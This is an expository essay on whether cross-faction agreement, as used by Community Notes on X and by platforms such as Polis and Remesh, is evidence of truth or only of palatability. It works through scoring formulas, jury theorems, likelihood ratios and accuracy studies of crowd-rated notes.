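# Whether agreement across factions tracks truth or only palatability

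## What cross-faction agreement is and how it is measured

Cross-faction agreement is approval of the same claim by people from factions that usually disagree. A faction, or camp, is a group whose members tend to agree with each other on disputed matters and disagree with another group. Supporters of rival parties are the obvious example, but any lasting division counts. Several online systems use cross-faction agreement to select statements for wider attention, a practice called bridging. The largest is Community Notes, on the social network X, where users write short corrections to posts and other users' ratings determine which corrections the public sees. Supporters of bridging argue that agreement between opponents is better evidence of truth than a vote count, while critics argue that it favors claims that offend nobody.

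In an invented example, someone posts that homicides in a city rose in the year after the council cut the police budget. Someone proposes a correction saying that homicides fell by 5%, according to the city's own figures. A hundred people rate the correction, 70 from a camp that wanted the cut and 30 from a camp that opposed it. It gets approval from 63 people in the larger camp and 6 in the smaller one. Majority rule counts all raters together regardless of camp, so the correction passes with 69%. It fails under a rule that requires approval from both camps, because only a fifth of the cut's opponents accept it. Whether the correction is true doesn't depend on the ratings, and neither rule involves checking the city's figures. The argument over bridging is about which rule is the better substitute for checking.

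### Two questions about truth

A procedure tracks truth if it approves true claims more often than false ones. Suppose that 100 claims go through some approval procedure, that 60 of them are in fact true, and that the results are these:

| | Approved | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| True | 12 | 48 |
| False | 3 | 37 |

This procedure tracks truth. It approves 20% of the true claims (12 out of 60), which is its coverage, and 7.5% of the false ones. Its precision, the share of approved claims that are true, is 80% (12 out of 15).

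"Does agreement track truth?" therefore combines two questions: what share of the claims that win agreement are true (precision), and what share of true claims win agreement (coverage). A high score on one is very little evidence of a high score on the other. A procedure that approved only one claim, a true one, would have perfect precision but coverage below 2%, while one that approved every claim would have full coverage but 60% precision.

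That last figure is also what drawing lots would achieve on average. Precision depends on the pool of claims as well as on the procedure. If only 10 of the 100 claims had been true, the procedure would have approved two true claims and about seven false ones at the same two approval rates, and precision would have dropped to roughly 23%.

The usual alternative explanation for agreement is palatability, meaning how acceptable a claim is to its audience for reasons other than its truth, such as tone, vagueness or fit with existing beliefs. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), in which Twitter's own researchers set out the Community Notes method, describes two ways palatability can distort ratings. Readers may dismiss a well-sourced note because it is combative or badly written, which reduces coverage. Large groups may also rate a misleading note helpful because it fits what they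 already believe, which reduces precision. A claim can be both true and palatable, so a finding that approved notes are easy to accept does not by itself count against them.

### How Community Notes scores a note

Twitter launched the system as a pilot called Birdwatch in January 2021 and renamed it Community Notes in late 2022. Contributors write notes on posts they think misleading, and other contributors rate each note "helpful," "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful." A note's truth therefore affects its ratings only as far as it affects how helpful raters judge the note to be.

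The pilot counted votes without regard to the raters' camps, though accounts of its rule differ. Wojcik and colleagues describe a supermajority rule under which 84% of a note's ratings had to be "helpful," whereas Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2026), in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, say the note with the most "helpful" ratings was chosen. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives 28 February 2022 as the date of the switch to bridging. In Asterisk's interview *The Making of Community Notes*, one of the builders recalls that the team had wanted from the start notes that people across the political spectrum would find helpful, and that it also had to think about manipulation because both the code and the data were open.

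The system infers raters' viewpoints from their past ratings rather than asking for their politics. Meta's *Community Notes*, a page about the similar program on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, explains the idea with three sports fans. Two of them rate the same five football notes helpful, and the third rates all five not helpful. Later, all three rate a note about the championship helpful. The third fan's approval is more informative than the agreement between the first two, who had rated alike before.

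X's version does this with a formula that predicts every rating:

rating = global mean + rater leniency + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

Ratings run from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful). The global mean is the general tendency of raters to approve, and rater leniency is how far one person departs from it. The two viewpoint factors place the rater and the note on a line of disagreement. Their product raises the predicted rating when both lie on the same side of zero and lowers it when they lie on opposite sides. The note intercept, which is the note's score, is the part of its appeal that viewpoint and leniency do not explain. Recommender systems use the same mathematics to find films that suit a particular viewer, but here the matching term is used only to remove viewpoint from the score.

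For example, suppose the global mean is 0.5, all raters are equally lenient, and one camp is at +1 and the other at −1. The predicted rating is then 0.5 plus the intercept plus the note factor for the camp at +1, and 0.5 plus the intercept minus the note factor for the camp at −1.

If both camps rate a note 1, both sums must equal 1, so the intercept is 0.5 and the factor is 0. If nine raters in the camp at +1 rate a note 1 and one rater in the camp at −1 rates it 0, the sum must equal 1 for the first camp and 0 for the second, so the intercept is 0 and the factor is 0.5. This note scores 0 even though 90% of its raters approved it, enough to pass the old 84% rule.

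In this simplified setting, the intercept is always the average of the two camps' approval rates, minus 0.5. Each camp has equal weight regardless of its size, so ninety-nine raters against one gives the same intercept as nine against one. A single rater can therefore have a large effect. In the nine-against-one case, if the lone opponent had rated the note 1, overall approval would have risen from 90% to 100% and the intercept from 0 to 0.5.

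The real system has to estimate all these numbers at once from patchy data. It looks for values that keep the squared gaps between predicted and actual ratings small, and it adds a penalty for large values. Wojcik and colleagues set the penalty weight at 0.15 for intercepts and 0.03 for factors. This fivefold difference matters most when only one camp has rated a note. If ten raters at +1 approve a note and nobody at −1 has rated it, any intercept and factor that add up to 0.5 will fit. With equal weights, the total penalty would be lowest at 0.25 for each. With the actual weights, and everything else in the small case held fixed, it is lowest at about 0.08 for the intercept and 0.42 for the factor. The formula therefore attributes most of the one-sided approval to viewpoint until someone from the other side rates the note.

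Wojcik and colleagues chose this deliberately. They preferred precision to recall, which is another word for coverage, because showing poor notes would endanger the community and its reputation. Their thresholds follow the same preference. A note with an intercept of 0.40 or more became "currently rated helpful" and went on display, one at −0.08 or less became "currently rated not helpful," and everything between needed more ratings. In the small case above, an intercept of 0.40 takes an average approval of 90% across the two camps: 90% in each, say, or 100% in one and 80% in the other. (The real global mean and the real distances between raters differ, so these percentages are only an illustration.)

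The code also filters raters before the final fit. It fits the model once, gives each note a provisional label, and drops raters whose early ratings matched those labels less than 66% of the time. It also applies some conditions to people who have written notes. In the 2022 data, these filters removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings. Judging raters by their agreement with the system's own outcome is called consensus-based auditing. Its drawback is that it excludes both careless raters and people who are often right when the prevailing judgment is wrong.

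Wojcik and colleagues also ran a survey test of the notes that the method selected, on readers who were not contributors.

### What X has changed since 2022

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) still gives 0.4 as the intercept a note must exceed, with the added condition that its factor be within 0.5 of zero. This condition excludes notes that tilt strongly toward one camp, even if their intercept is high. The lower threshold has moved slightly, to −0.05 in *Gaming Consensus* (2026). According to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025), the intercept of a note already on display can fall to 0.39 before the note stops being shown.

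X has added many features to that core. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) lists extra models for particular topics and groups of raters, a new aggregation step, and minimum numbers of net helpful ratings. *Gaming Consensus* also lists a check for cliques of raters, a model that predicts changes in a note's status, and a waiting period in which provisionally helpful notes gather more ratings. According to a public comment to Meta's Oversight Board (2025), X announced a pilot of a new way to aggregate note scores in November 2025, in response to complaints that notes appeared too slowly.

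The dataset is also much larger now. The 2022 model was fitted to 7,088 notes and 3,261 raters. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the basic model on data from June 2026 with 2.33 million notes, 1.07 million raters and 212.9 million ratings. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*, though contributors' ratings still determine which notes appear.

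X's code can display only notes that call a post misleading. *Fact-check?* (2026), an audit of the scoring code as it stood on 20 August 2026, found that both rules that promote notes to display carry this restriction, while the rules that reject notes apply to all of them. If opponents agree that a disputed post is accurate, X therefore cannot show that agreement.

Some notes are also "not approved" because too few people rated them. A note now generally needs at least 10 ratings before it can appear and 5 before raters can reject it. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) found that 54% of the undecided notes of June 2026 had fewer than 10 ratings, which is weak evidence that the two camps disagreed about them. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X publishes 10.85% of all notes, but that figure includes both true and false notes, so coverage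 of true notes could be higher or lower.

Notes can also lose their approval. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) followed the 43,782 notes that X had displayed, out of 437,396 written up to mid-2024, and found that 30.2% later lost their helpful status. Measured precision can therefore depend on whether the study counts every note ever displayed or only those that stayed on display.

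### Polis, Remesh and the choice of groups

Community Notes places raters on a continuous line. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) compares two public consultation platforms that sort people into separate groups instead. On Polis, which informed Taiwan's policy on ridesharing, participants submit comments and vote on one another's. The software projects the votes onto a plane, finds clusters of people who vote alike, and multiplies the clusters' approval rates to get a comment's score. Remesh, which the United Nations used for peacebuilding in Libya, usually works with groups that the organizers fix in advance, such as Israelis and Palestinians. It scores a comment by its lowest approval rate in any group.

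Both methods give a low score to a comment that one side rejects outright and the top score to one that everyone approves, but they can rank the comments in between differently. Blair and colleagues consider two groups that make up 70% and 30% of the participants, and a comment that 60% of all participants approve. That approval could come from 60% of each group, or from 43% of the larger group and all of the smaller one. Remesh's rule ranks the comment higher in the first case, while Polis's ranks it higher in the second. The table shows both cases alongside the earlier examples. Its intercepts are those of the simplified setting, without penalties.

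| Case | Approval in each camp | Share of all raters | Note intercept | Polis (product) | Remesh (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both camps unanimous | 100% and 100% | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nine raters against one | 100% and 0% | 90% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Homicide correction | 90% and 20% | 69% | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Even support | 60% and 60% | 60% | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Lopsided support | 43% and 100% | 60% | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

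Blair and colleagues attribute the difference between Polis and Remesh to two ideas of what a bridge is. Remesh's minimum rewards proportionality, meaning that approvers come from each group in proportion to its size. Polis's product rewards connectivity, the number of pairs of approvers from different groups. With 100 participants, support at equal rates in both groups yields 42 × 18 = 756 such pairs, while lopsided support yields 30 × 30 = 900. The everyday notion of agreement between opponents doesn't determine which idea is better.

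The choice of groups can matter more than the formula. For example, 100 people might be split evenly between two parties, with half of each party living in the city and half in the country. If all 50 city dwellers approve a statement, along with five country dwellers from each party, the statement has 60% support in both parties and looks like common ground. Divided by residence, the same votes amount to 100% support in the city and 20% in the country, much as for the homicide correction.

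Blair and colleagues' main complaint about existing methods is that they rely on a single division of the participants and may miss other important ones. To score a comment, their alternative uses each comment in turn to split people into those who approve it and those who do not, measures how well the scored comment does on both sides of each split, and averages over all the splits. One version scores a comment by how much its approvers disagree with one another about everything else. In tests on votes from French presidential elections and from Polis, these scores were more robust to missing votes than those from Polis's own method.

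The same complaint applies to Community Notes. Wojcik and colleagues modeled only one line of disagreement because a second barely improved predictions on their small dataset, and they expected to add more as the number of contributors grew. X still uses one, although Andreou and Sirivianos find a second in the current data. "Raters who usually disagree" therefore means raters who disagree along the line that best fits past ratings, which may not be the line that matters for the claim in question.

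### What bridging is for

Blair and colleagues trace the idea of bridging to a 2022 work by Aviv Ovadya. Wojcik and colleagues say the term "bridging-based ranking" came into use while they were developing and releasing their own method. Wojcik and colleagues also mention earlier related systems, including Polis and a leaderboard of Twitter users whose posts both Democrats and Republicans had liked.

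Proponents of bridging wanted to reduce division. Social media feeds mostly rank posts by engagement (clicks, replies and shares), which rewards posts that inflame one side against the other. Bridging was meant to reverse that incentive. Its proponents aim to increase mutual understanding and trust across divides, so that people can argue, deliberate or cooperate productively, and they say explicitly that they do not want everyone to believe the same things. Accuracy is not part of their goal, although they suggest, as a rule of thumb in favor of the method, that approval from unexpected supporters tends to go with accuracy.

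X, by contrast, describes Community Notes as a way to create "a better informed world," which is a goal about knowledge. A statement can easily serve one goal without serving the other. A true correction that humiliates one camp may badly damage trust between the camps, while a false belief that both hold does that trust no harm. A statement such as "everyone deserves to feel safe at home" can bring people together without informing anyone. Mohammadi and colleagues report a similar contrast between Community Notes and professional fact-checking. Fact-checkers usually present their work as a search for truth based on evidence, whereas Community Notes depends on consensus among people with different perspectives. Whether that consensus is also evidence of truth depends on why those people agree.

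## Why agreement between opponents can be evidence of truth

People who treat agreement between opponents as evidence of truth rely on four premises:

1. Each camp responds to truth at least a little, so it accepts a true claim more readily than a similar false one.
2. Each camp is also biased. It accepts claims that suit it too easily and resists claims that don't.
3. The two biases point in opposite directions, so a claim that suits one camp is unwelcome to the other.
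4. Apart from these biases, the camps make their mistakes independently.

If all four hold, bias can explain why one camp approves a claim, but not why both do. In the homicide example, people who wanted the police budget cut have a motive to believe that homicides fell, and people who opposed the cut have a motive to doubt it. If the opponents accept the correction anyway, the most likely reason is that the city's figures support it.

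### Condorcet's jury theorem and correlated votes

The oldest mathematical argument for trusting agreement, made by the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet in 1785, does not involve factions. He considered a group voting between two answers, one of them correct. He assumed that each voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to reach a correct majority than a smaller one, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the voters to repeated tosses of a coin biased toward the truth.

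If three voters are each independently right 60% of the time, their majority is right 64.8% of the time. That is the chance that all three are right (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216) plus the chance that exactly two are, which can happen in three ways (3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432). A majority of 101 such voters is right about 98% of the time.

The theorem doesn't depend on which camps the voters belong to. If ten of these voters split nine to one on a claim that was initially as likely to be true as false, the odds are about 26 to 1 that the nine are right. A rule that scored the claim zero because the lone dissenter came from the other camp would ignore good evidence. Bridging can therefore improve on a vote count only where Condorcet's assumptions fail, and the least realistic of these is that voters judge independently.

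Voters can make the same mistakes without talking to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists common causes that link votes even in a secret ballot: shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and shared conditions such as noise or heat. The resulting correlation is usually positive. If a lying witness has fooled one juror, the same witness has probably fooled others.

Suppose the shared evidence is sound in three cases out of four and misleading in the fourth. Voters are right 70% of the time when it is sound and 30% of the time when it misleads, so each is still right 60% of the time. A majority of three is right 64.2% of the time, barely less than before. But a majority of 101 is right only 75% of the time, down from 98%, because most voters are wrong in the quarter of cases where the evidence misleads. Adding more voters can't raise accuracy above 75%.

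*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) reviews earlier work in which a single influential source limits a group's accuracy, however large the group becomes. In the paper's own simulations, voters repeatedly copied or opposed people they met in a network. Networks with dominant hubs produced stronger correlations and less accurate majorities than networks with a spatial structure. A political camp whose members all follow the same few commentators resembles a network with dominant hubs, and agreement among ninety-nine of its members may be little better evidence than the opinion of one. That is a reason to give each camp equal weight regardless of its size.

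Ladha (1991), in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes*, extended the theorem to votes that are not independent. According to Braha and de Aguiar's summary of the version published in 1992, negative dependence between groups can raise a majority's accuracy even when some voters are poorly informed, because one voter's error then tends to coincide with another's correct choice.

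Suppose three voters judge ten claims. On nine of the claims exactly one voter is wrong, each equally often, and on the tenth all three are wrong. Each voter is right on only six claims, but the majority is right on nine. Political opponents can produce a similar pattern. When a claim flatters one camp, its members tend to believe it too readily and their rivals tend to doubt it too much, so the two camps seldom make the same mistake. However, Ladha's result concerns majorities, and a rule that requires approval from both camps needs a separate calculation.

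### How much joint approval is worth

Suppose a claim suits one camp (the friendly one) and is unwelcome to the other (the hostile one). The acceptance rates below are invented. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a camp is to accept the claim if it is true than if it is false.

| | Accepts a true claim | Accepts a false claim | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly camp | 90% | 70% | 1.3 |
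| Hostile camp | 40% | 5% | 8 |
| Both camps | 36% | 3.5% | 10.3 |

The bottom row multiplies the two rows above it, which is valid if the camps' errors are independent. Multiplying a person's prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives their updated odds. When both camps approve, someone who gave the claim a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1, moves to odds of about 10 to 1, or 91%. Someone who started at 10% reaches only 53%.

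Joint approval is strong evidence that a claim is true, but belief in the claim moves much less when the camps fail to agree. They fail to agree on 64% of true claims and 96.5% of false ones, a likelihood ratio of 0.66, so a belief of 50% falls only to 40%.

This asymmetry arises because joint approval is rare. Before anyone votes, the probability-weighted average of the possible later beliefs must equal the present belief. If the present belief is 50%, there is about a 20% chance that both camps will approve and an 80% chance that they won't, so a 41-point rise if they do balances a 10-point fall if they don't.

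Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in *Social Epistemology*, distinguish between voting rules that treat a failed vote as a "no" and rules under which the group abstains unless one answer has enough support. A fall to 40% is a reason to abstain, but it is far from showing that the claim is false.

The 40% figure is also an average over three quite different results:

| Friendly camp | Hostile camp | Of 1,000 true claims | Of 1,000 false claims | Belief, starting from 50% |
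|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | Approves | 360 | 35 | 91% |
| Approves | Rejects | 540 | 665 | 45% |
| Rejects | Approves | 40 | 15 | 73% |
| Rejects | Rejects | 60 | 285 | 17% |

The most common reason a claim fails is a partisan split, which hardly changes an observer's belief in the claim. An observer who learns only that a claim failed can't tell whether the camps split over it or both rejected it.

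Nearly all the information in joint approval comes from the hostile camp. Its approval alone raises the belief from 50% to 89%, and the friendly camp's approval adds two more points. Friendly approval alone raises the belief only to 56%. Requiring both camps to approve ensures that the hostile one does, even when we don't know in advance which camp that is. A general rule needs this because the camp that is hostile to one claim will be friendly to the next.

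The effect of opposition can be isolated by changing the pair of reviewers while keeping each reviewer's overall record the same. Suppose that every reviewer is friendly to half of all claims and hostile to the other half, with the acceptance rates given above. Each then accepts 65% of true claims and 37.5% of false ones. What their joint approval is worth depends on how their biases line up:

| The two reviewers' biases | True claims both accept | False claims both accept | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% |
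|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction | 48.5% | 24.6% | 2.0 | 66% |
| Unrelated | 42.3% | 14.1% | 3.0 | 75% |
| Opposite directions | 36.0% | 3.5% | 10.3 | 91% |

The reviewers here are all equally good. Joint approval is much more convincing when two reviewers have opposite biases, because they rarely accept the same false claim. This is the negative correlation that Ladha studied. But opposed reviewers also jointly approve fewer true claims, 36% compared with 48.5% for reviewers who share a bias.

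### Biased advisers

Political scientists and economists have drawn similar conclusions about advice. Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, modeled how a rational decision maker uses imperfect advisers. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied Calvert's model to foreign policy and argued that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser, such as a hawk who advises against an attack, gives a leader information that a neutral adviser can't.

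The same thing happens with the invented camps. Compare the hostile camp with a neutral reviewer who accepts 70% of true claims and 30% of false ones. If true and false claims are equally common, the neutral reviewer is right 70% of the time and the hostile camp 67.5%. But the neutral reviewer's approval has a likelihood ratio of only 2.3, compared with 8 for the hostile camp's.

Calvert found that under certain reasonable circumstances a rational decision maker should practice selective exposure, which means favoring sources that lean the decision maker's own way. This is compatible with bridging, though it may look like the opposite, because in both an adviser's verdict is most informative when it goes against the adviser's own bias. A leader who already favors a policy will go ahead unless something changes their mind, and a warning from an adviser who also favors it is especially hard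 to dismiss. The friendly camp's rejection is more informative than its approval, since rejection lowers a belief of 50% to 25%, whereas approval raises it only to 56%.

Lawyers use this reasoning when they give weight to admissions against interest. A person who admits owing money is easier to believe than one who claims to be owed it. But people don't always apply the principle well. In the experiment *Audi Alteram Partem*, 201 participants guessed the color of a ball from an urn after consulting an expert. Some "Blue Experts" knew the color and reported it truthfully, while the rest knew nothing and always said blue, so a Blue Expert who said red had to be right. Yet participants guessed blue at least 14.5% of the time in situations where the report made red the better guess, including this one.

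*A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) contains the closest formal counterpart to bridging. In its model, a decision maker consults two experts in turn, each of whom has a stake in the decision. Consulting the second expert is always beneficial if the two are biased in opposite directions, and never beneficial if they are biased in the same direction. Even opposed experts don't reveal everything they know in a single round, but they may do so in an extended debate where they can rebut each other.

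These experts choose their words to steer the decision, and raters may do so too. If a camp expects its approval to get an embarrassing correction displayed, it has a reason to withhold that approval even when it privately accepts the facts. The approvals it does give are therefore stronger evidence, but fewer corrections are displayed.

Extreme bias can make an adviser useless. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) considers a leader with two advisers, one aligned with the leader and the other better informed but more biased. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may at first drop the aligned adviser to keep the informed one truthful, but eventually replaces the informed one. In the likelihood-ratio model, extreme hostility makes agreement rare but no less convincing. If the hostile camp accepted only 4% of true claims and 0.5% of false ones, its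 approval would still have a likelihood ratio of 8. But only 3.6% of true claims would win both camps' approval, and failure to win it would lower a belief of 50% only to 49%.

### How well the premises hold

The likelihood ratio of 10 depends most on the assumption that the hostile camp responds to truth. If that camp judged claims purely by whom they helped, it would approve true and false claims equally often, and its approval would carry no information about which were true. Palatability can weaken the evidence without eliminating it. Suppose courteous wording raises the hostile camp's acceptance of both true and false claims by ten percentage points, so that it accepts 50% of true claims and 15% of false ones. Its likelihood ratio drops from 8 to 3.3, and approval by both camps raises a belief of 50% to 81% instead of 91%.

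Reflexive opposition also makes a group less accurate. In Braha and de Aguiar's model, if voters switch with any regularity to the opposite of what they hear, a very large electorate is no more accurate than a coin toss. A camp that rejects claims because its rivals accept them is not judging independently.

The hostile camp does not have to be very competent, however. In the example, it rejects 60% of true claims, but its approval is still strong evidence. *The Wisdom of the Crowd*, a philosophy research plan from Uppsala University, similarly suggests that agreement with people less reliable than oneself may support a belief, even if disagreement with them would be no reason to doubt it.

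The argument doesn't require political camps to be biased, though few people would dispute that they are. If two neutral reviewers with independent errors each accept 70% of true claims and 30% of false ones, their joint approval raises a belief from 50% to 84%. It is harder to be sure that the camps' biases point in opposite directions on the claim at hand. People who disagree about most things can still want the same conclusion. Boaz Miller, in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, gives the example of leaders of the world's orthodox religions, who disagree about fundamental doctrine but all reject homosexuality. He argues that this accidental agreement lends their view no support. In the numerical example, if both camps were biased in favor of a claim, their joint approval would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.7 and raise a belief from 50% to 62%. Two Community Notes raters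 who usually disagree may likewise share a motive on a particular note.

If the acceptance rates are right, agreement between the camps is evidence of truth even when their errors aren't independent. The hostile camp accepts 5% of false claims, so the two camps can jointly accept at most 5%. If one camp accepts 90% of true claims and the other accepts 40%, they must overlap on at least 30%. The likelihood ratio is therefore at least 6, and learning that both camps accept a claim should raise a 50% belief in it to at least 86%.

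The main difficulty is knowing whether the 5% applies to the kind of claim in question, because a camp can be good at rejecting unwelcome falsehoods in general but bad at it on a particular subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar tension in jury theorems. People's errors are plausibly independent only among cases that share the same evidence and circumstances, because those common causes then no longer vary. But in some of these narrow groups of cases, the evidence misleads almost everybody, and the assumption that people are competent fails.

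This matters for Community Notes because both camps read the same note and can follow the same link. *The Wisdom of the Crowd* proposes that people's beliefs are independent to the extent that they are not open to the same worries about reliability. By that standard, approval from the other camp largely answers the worry that a note's supporters are partisan. It does little to address the worry that the city's homicide figures are wrong, since an error in the figures would mislead both camps.

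### Other explanations for agreement

Philosophers of science face the same problem when they ask whether scientific consensus is evidence that a theory is true. Alvin Goldman proposed what amounts to a likelihood-ratio test, in which a second person's agreement counts as evidence only to the extent that the person is more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false. Followers who repeat whatever a guru tells them therefore add no evidence, however many there are.

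Aviezer Tucker argued that shared knowledge is the best explanation of a consensus if nobody was coerced into it, the group is large, and no subgroup shares an interest, ideology or other trait that could explain the agreement within it. Under these conditions, he thought it very unlikely that many different biases would lead everyone to the same view. Soviet scientists' support for Lysenko's biology does not meet these conditions, because dissenters risked the Gulag.

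Miller replies in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013) that different biases can easily favor the same conclusion. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical researchers agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. A bacterium caused the ulcers at issue, but several unrelated influences kept people from accepting this. A prominent scientist had published an apparent refutation of the bacterial theory in 1954. Accepted physiology made it seem implausible that bacteria could live in the stomach. Drug companies earned more from patients who took antacids continually than they would from a single course of antibiotics.

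Miller also points out that people who know the truth may fail to agree because of rivalry or misunderstanding, so consensus may be improbable even when a claim is true. This objection weakens the case for bridging less. In the numerical example, the factions jointly approve only 36% of true claims, but their approval is still good evidence because they jointly approve a far smaller share of false ones.

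Miller accepts that a consensus can justify belief, provided that knowledge explains it better than luck, systematic error or some motive other than truth. Such motives can be respectable. In 1956 leading American geneticists signed a joint report on atomic radiation that hid major disagreements about safe doses, partly because they feared losing authority over the subject to physicists and partly because they thought the public would cope badly with scientific uncertainty. Miller sets three conditions to rule out these other explanations, and a consensus can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

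One of Miller's conditions is social calibration: the parties must share standards of evidence and mean the same thing by their basic terms. His example of a failure is the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo, where delegates agreed on a document that, according to one study, left terms such as "reproductive rights" open to different readings. He also holds that agreement among randomly chosen survey respondents cannot amount to knowledge, because pollsters don't check that everyone understood the question the same way, and a different wording could change the result. Raters on Community Notes are closer to survey respondents than to a research community. Each decides separately what "helpful" means, and they may approve the same note for different reasons. Still, their agreement can be strong evidence that a note is true without amounting to knowledge in Miller's sense.

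He also requires apparent consilience of evidence, meaning that varied lines of evidence all seem to support the claim. Cross-faction approval doesn't supply this. If two camps approve a correction that cites one set of police statistics, both have checked the same evidence. The second camp may catch a misquotation or a misleading comparison, but its check can't replace a second source, such as hospital or coroners' records.

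Bridging comes closest to meeting the remaining condition, social diversity. Miller defends this condition with a thought experiment in which many kinds of studies find that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, but all turn out to have been funded by tobacco companies. The evidence is still varied, but a common interest now explains it better than the truth does. He therefore wants a consensus to include researchers with and without industry ties, as well as smokers and non-smokers. He compares diversity to the design of a randomized trial, which has to control for both known influences and those nobody has thought of. Community Notes controls for such influences only in part because it uses a single line of disagreement, and approvers from both ends may share a profession, an income level or a favorite news source.

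Jacob Stegenga disagrees that social diversity is necessary in principle. According to Miller, Stegenga thinks a sound procedure must include all the available evidence, judge it by several criteria and limit how freely people can interpret it. Diversity tends to accompany the first two, but rigorous methods can achieve the third, and too much diversity may even hinder it. This is plausible for a panel of scientists who agree on how to weigh studies. Volunteer raters share no such methods, so a system that relies on their votes needs diversity among them much more.

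## How accurate the claims that win agreement have been

The most direct evidence on how often Community Notes are accurate comes from *Characteristics of X's (Twitter) Community Notes Addressing COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation*, a 2024 study in *JAMA*. A team led by John Ayers at the University of California San Diego judged 97.5% of the vaccine notes it examined to be entirely accurate.

### COVID-19 vaccine notes

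The university's own account, the Qualcomm Institute's *Study Finds X's (Formerly Twitter's) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers*, reports that 657 of the 45,783 notes from the year ending 12 December 2023 concerned COVID-19 vaccination. According to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*, the team reviewed a random sample of 205 notes, with reviewers including an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist. They rated 2% of the notes partially accurate, because these dealt with conclusions that scientists still debate, and one note (0.5%) inaccurate. The reviewers agreed on 96% of the accuracy ratings before resolving their disagreements. Highly credible sources, such as peer-reviewed studies, were cited in 49% of the notes, moderately credible ones, such as major news outlets or fact-checkers, in 44%, and sources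 such as blogs and tabloids in 7%.

With 205 notes, sampling error alone means the true figure could be between about 94% and 99%. It is less clear whether the result extends to other topics. About half of the notes (51%) concerned side effects that people attributed to the vaccines, and 37% concerned conspiracy theories. Nimit Desai, one of the study's authors, said that the notes typically addressed "obvious misinformation." *X's Community Notes Are a Model for Public Health Success*, by two of his co-authors, Allen and Ayers, attributes the accuracy partly to a narrow focus on clear factual errors, such as the belief that vaccines contain 5G chips. A note denying that is much easier to get right than one about whether a cut in police funding caused a rise in crime.

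The team also sampled only notes that X had displayed, so we can't tell from the 97.5% figure alone how much the ratings contributed. The table shows what that figure would imply about the value of approval, depending on how accurate the proposed notes were before anyone rated them.

| Share of proposed notes that were accurate | Likelihood ratio of approval |
|---|---|
| 97.5% | 1 |
| 90% | 4.3 |
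| 80% | 9.8 |
| 50% | 39 |

How much the ratings improved accuracy depends on how many of the proposed vaccine notes were already right. If half were wrong, the raters were very good at selecting accurate ones, but if 97.5% were already right, the ratings did nothing for accuracy.

### Lay judgments compared with those of fact-checkers

Saeed, Traub and colleagues (2022), in *Crowdsourced Fact-Checking at Twitter*, compared Birdwatch contributors with professional fact-checkers. They searched a database of 76,769 professional fact-checks for the claims in 11,871 tweets that contributors had annotated by September 2021. With the help of paid workers, they matched 2,208 tweets to fact-checks. Fact-checkers had reached a definite verdict on 1,793 of these, and the table compares their verdicts with the majority label from each tweet's note writers.

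| Fact-checkers' verdict | Contributors: misleading | Contributors: not misleading | Contributors tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | 126 | 9 | 9 |
| Mostly credible | 44 | 7 | 5 |
| Not credible | 1,476 | 62 | 55 |

Contributors and fact-checkers agreed on 1,492 tweets, or 83%. However, fact-checkers rated 89% of the claims not credible, so someone who called every tweet misleading would have agreed with them more often than the contributors did. Contributors applied the "misleading" label to 93% of the claims that fact-checkers rated not credible, but also to 88% of those rated credible.

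Many of these disagreements are not errors. Saeed and colleagues found that they arose most often when a tweet made several claims and the note addressed one while the fact-check addressed another. In one case, a fact-checker correctly confirmed that Joe Biden had said he came to the Senate 120 years ago, and the note correctly explained that he was joking.

The table also covers notes that raters never approved. When Saeed and colleagues kept only notes that passed the 84% supermajority rule, 533 tweets remained, and 333 notes agreed with the fact-checkers. If each of those notes belongs to a different tweet, notes and fact-checkers agreed on 62% of the tweets, compared with 68% of all 2,208 tweets before the filter. There is no sign in these rough figures that supermajority approval improved accuracy. They don't measure the effect of bridging, which Twitter had not yet adopted.

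*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, by Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), provides better evidence for balanced crowds. (Jennifer Allen is not the Matthew Allen of the vaccine study.) The researchers used 207 articles from Facebook, whose systems had picked them out for reasons such as wide sharing or signs of being misleading. They paid 1,128 Americans to rate the accuracy of 20 articles each from the headline and opening lines alone. Three professional fact-checkers researched all 207. The researchers averaged the ratings of small crowds with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, which gives each party equal weight, much as the note intercept does.

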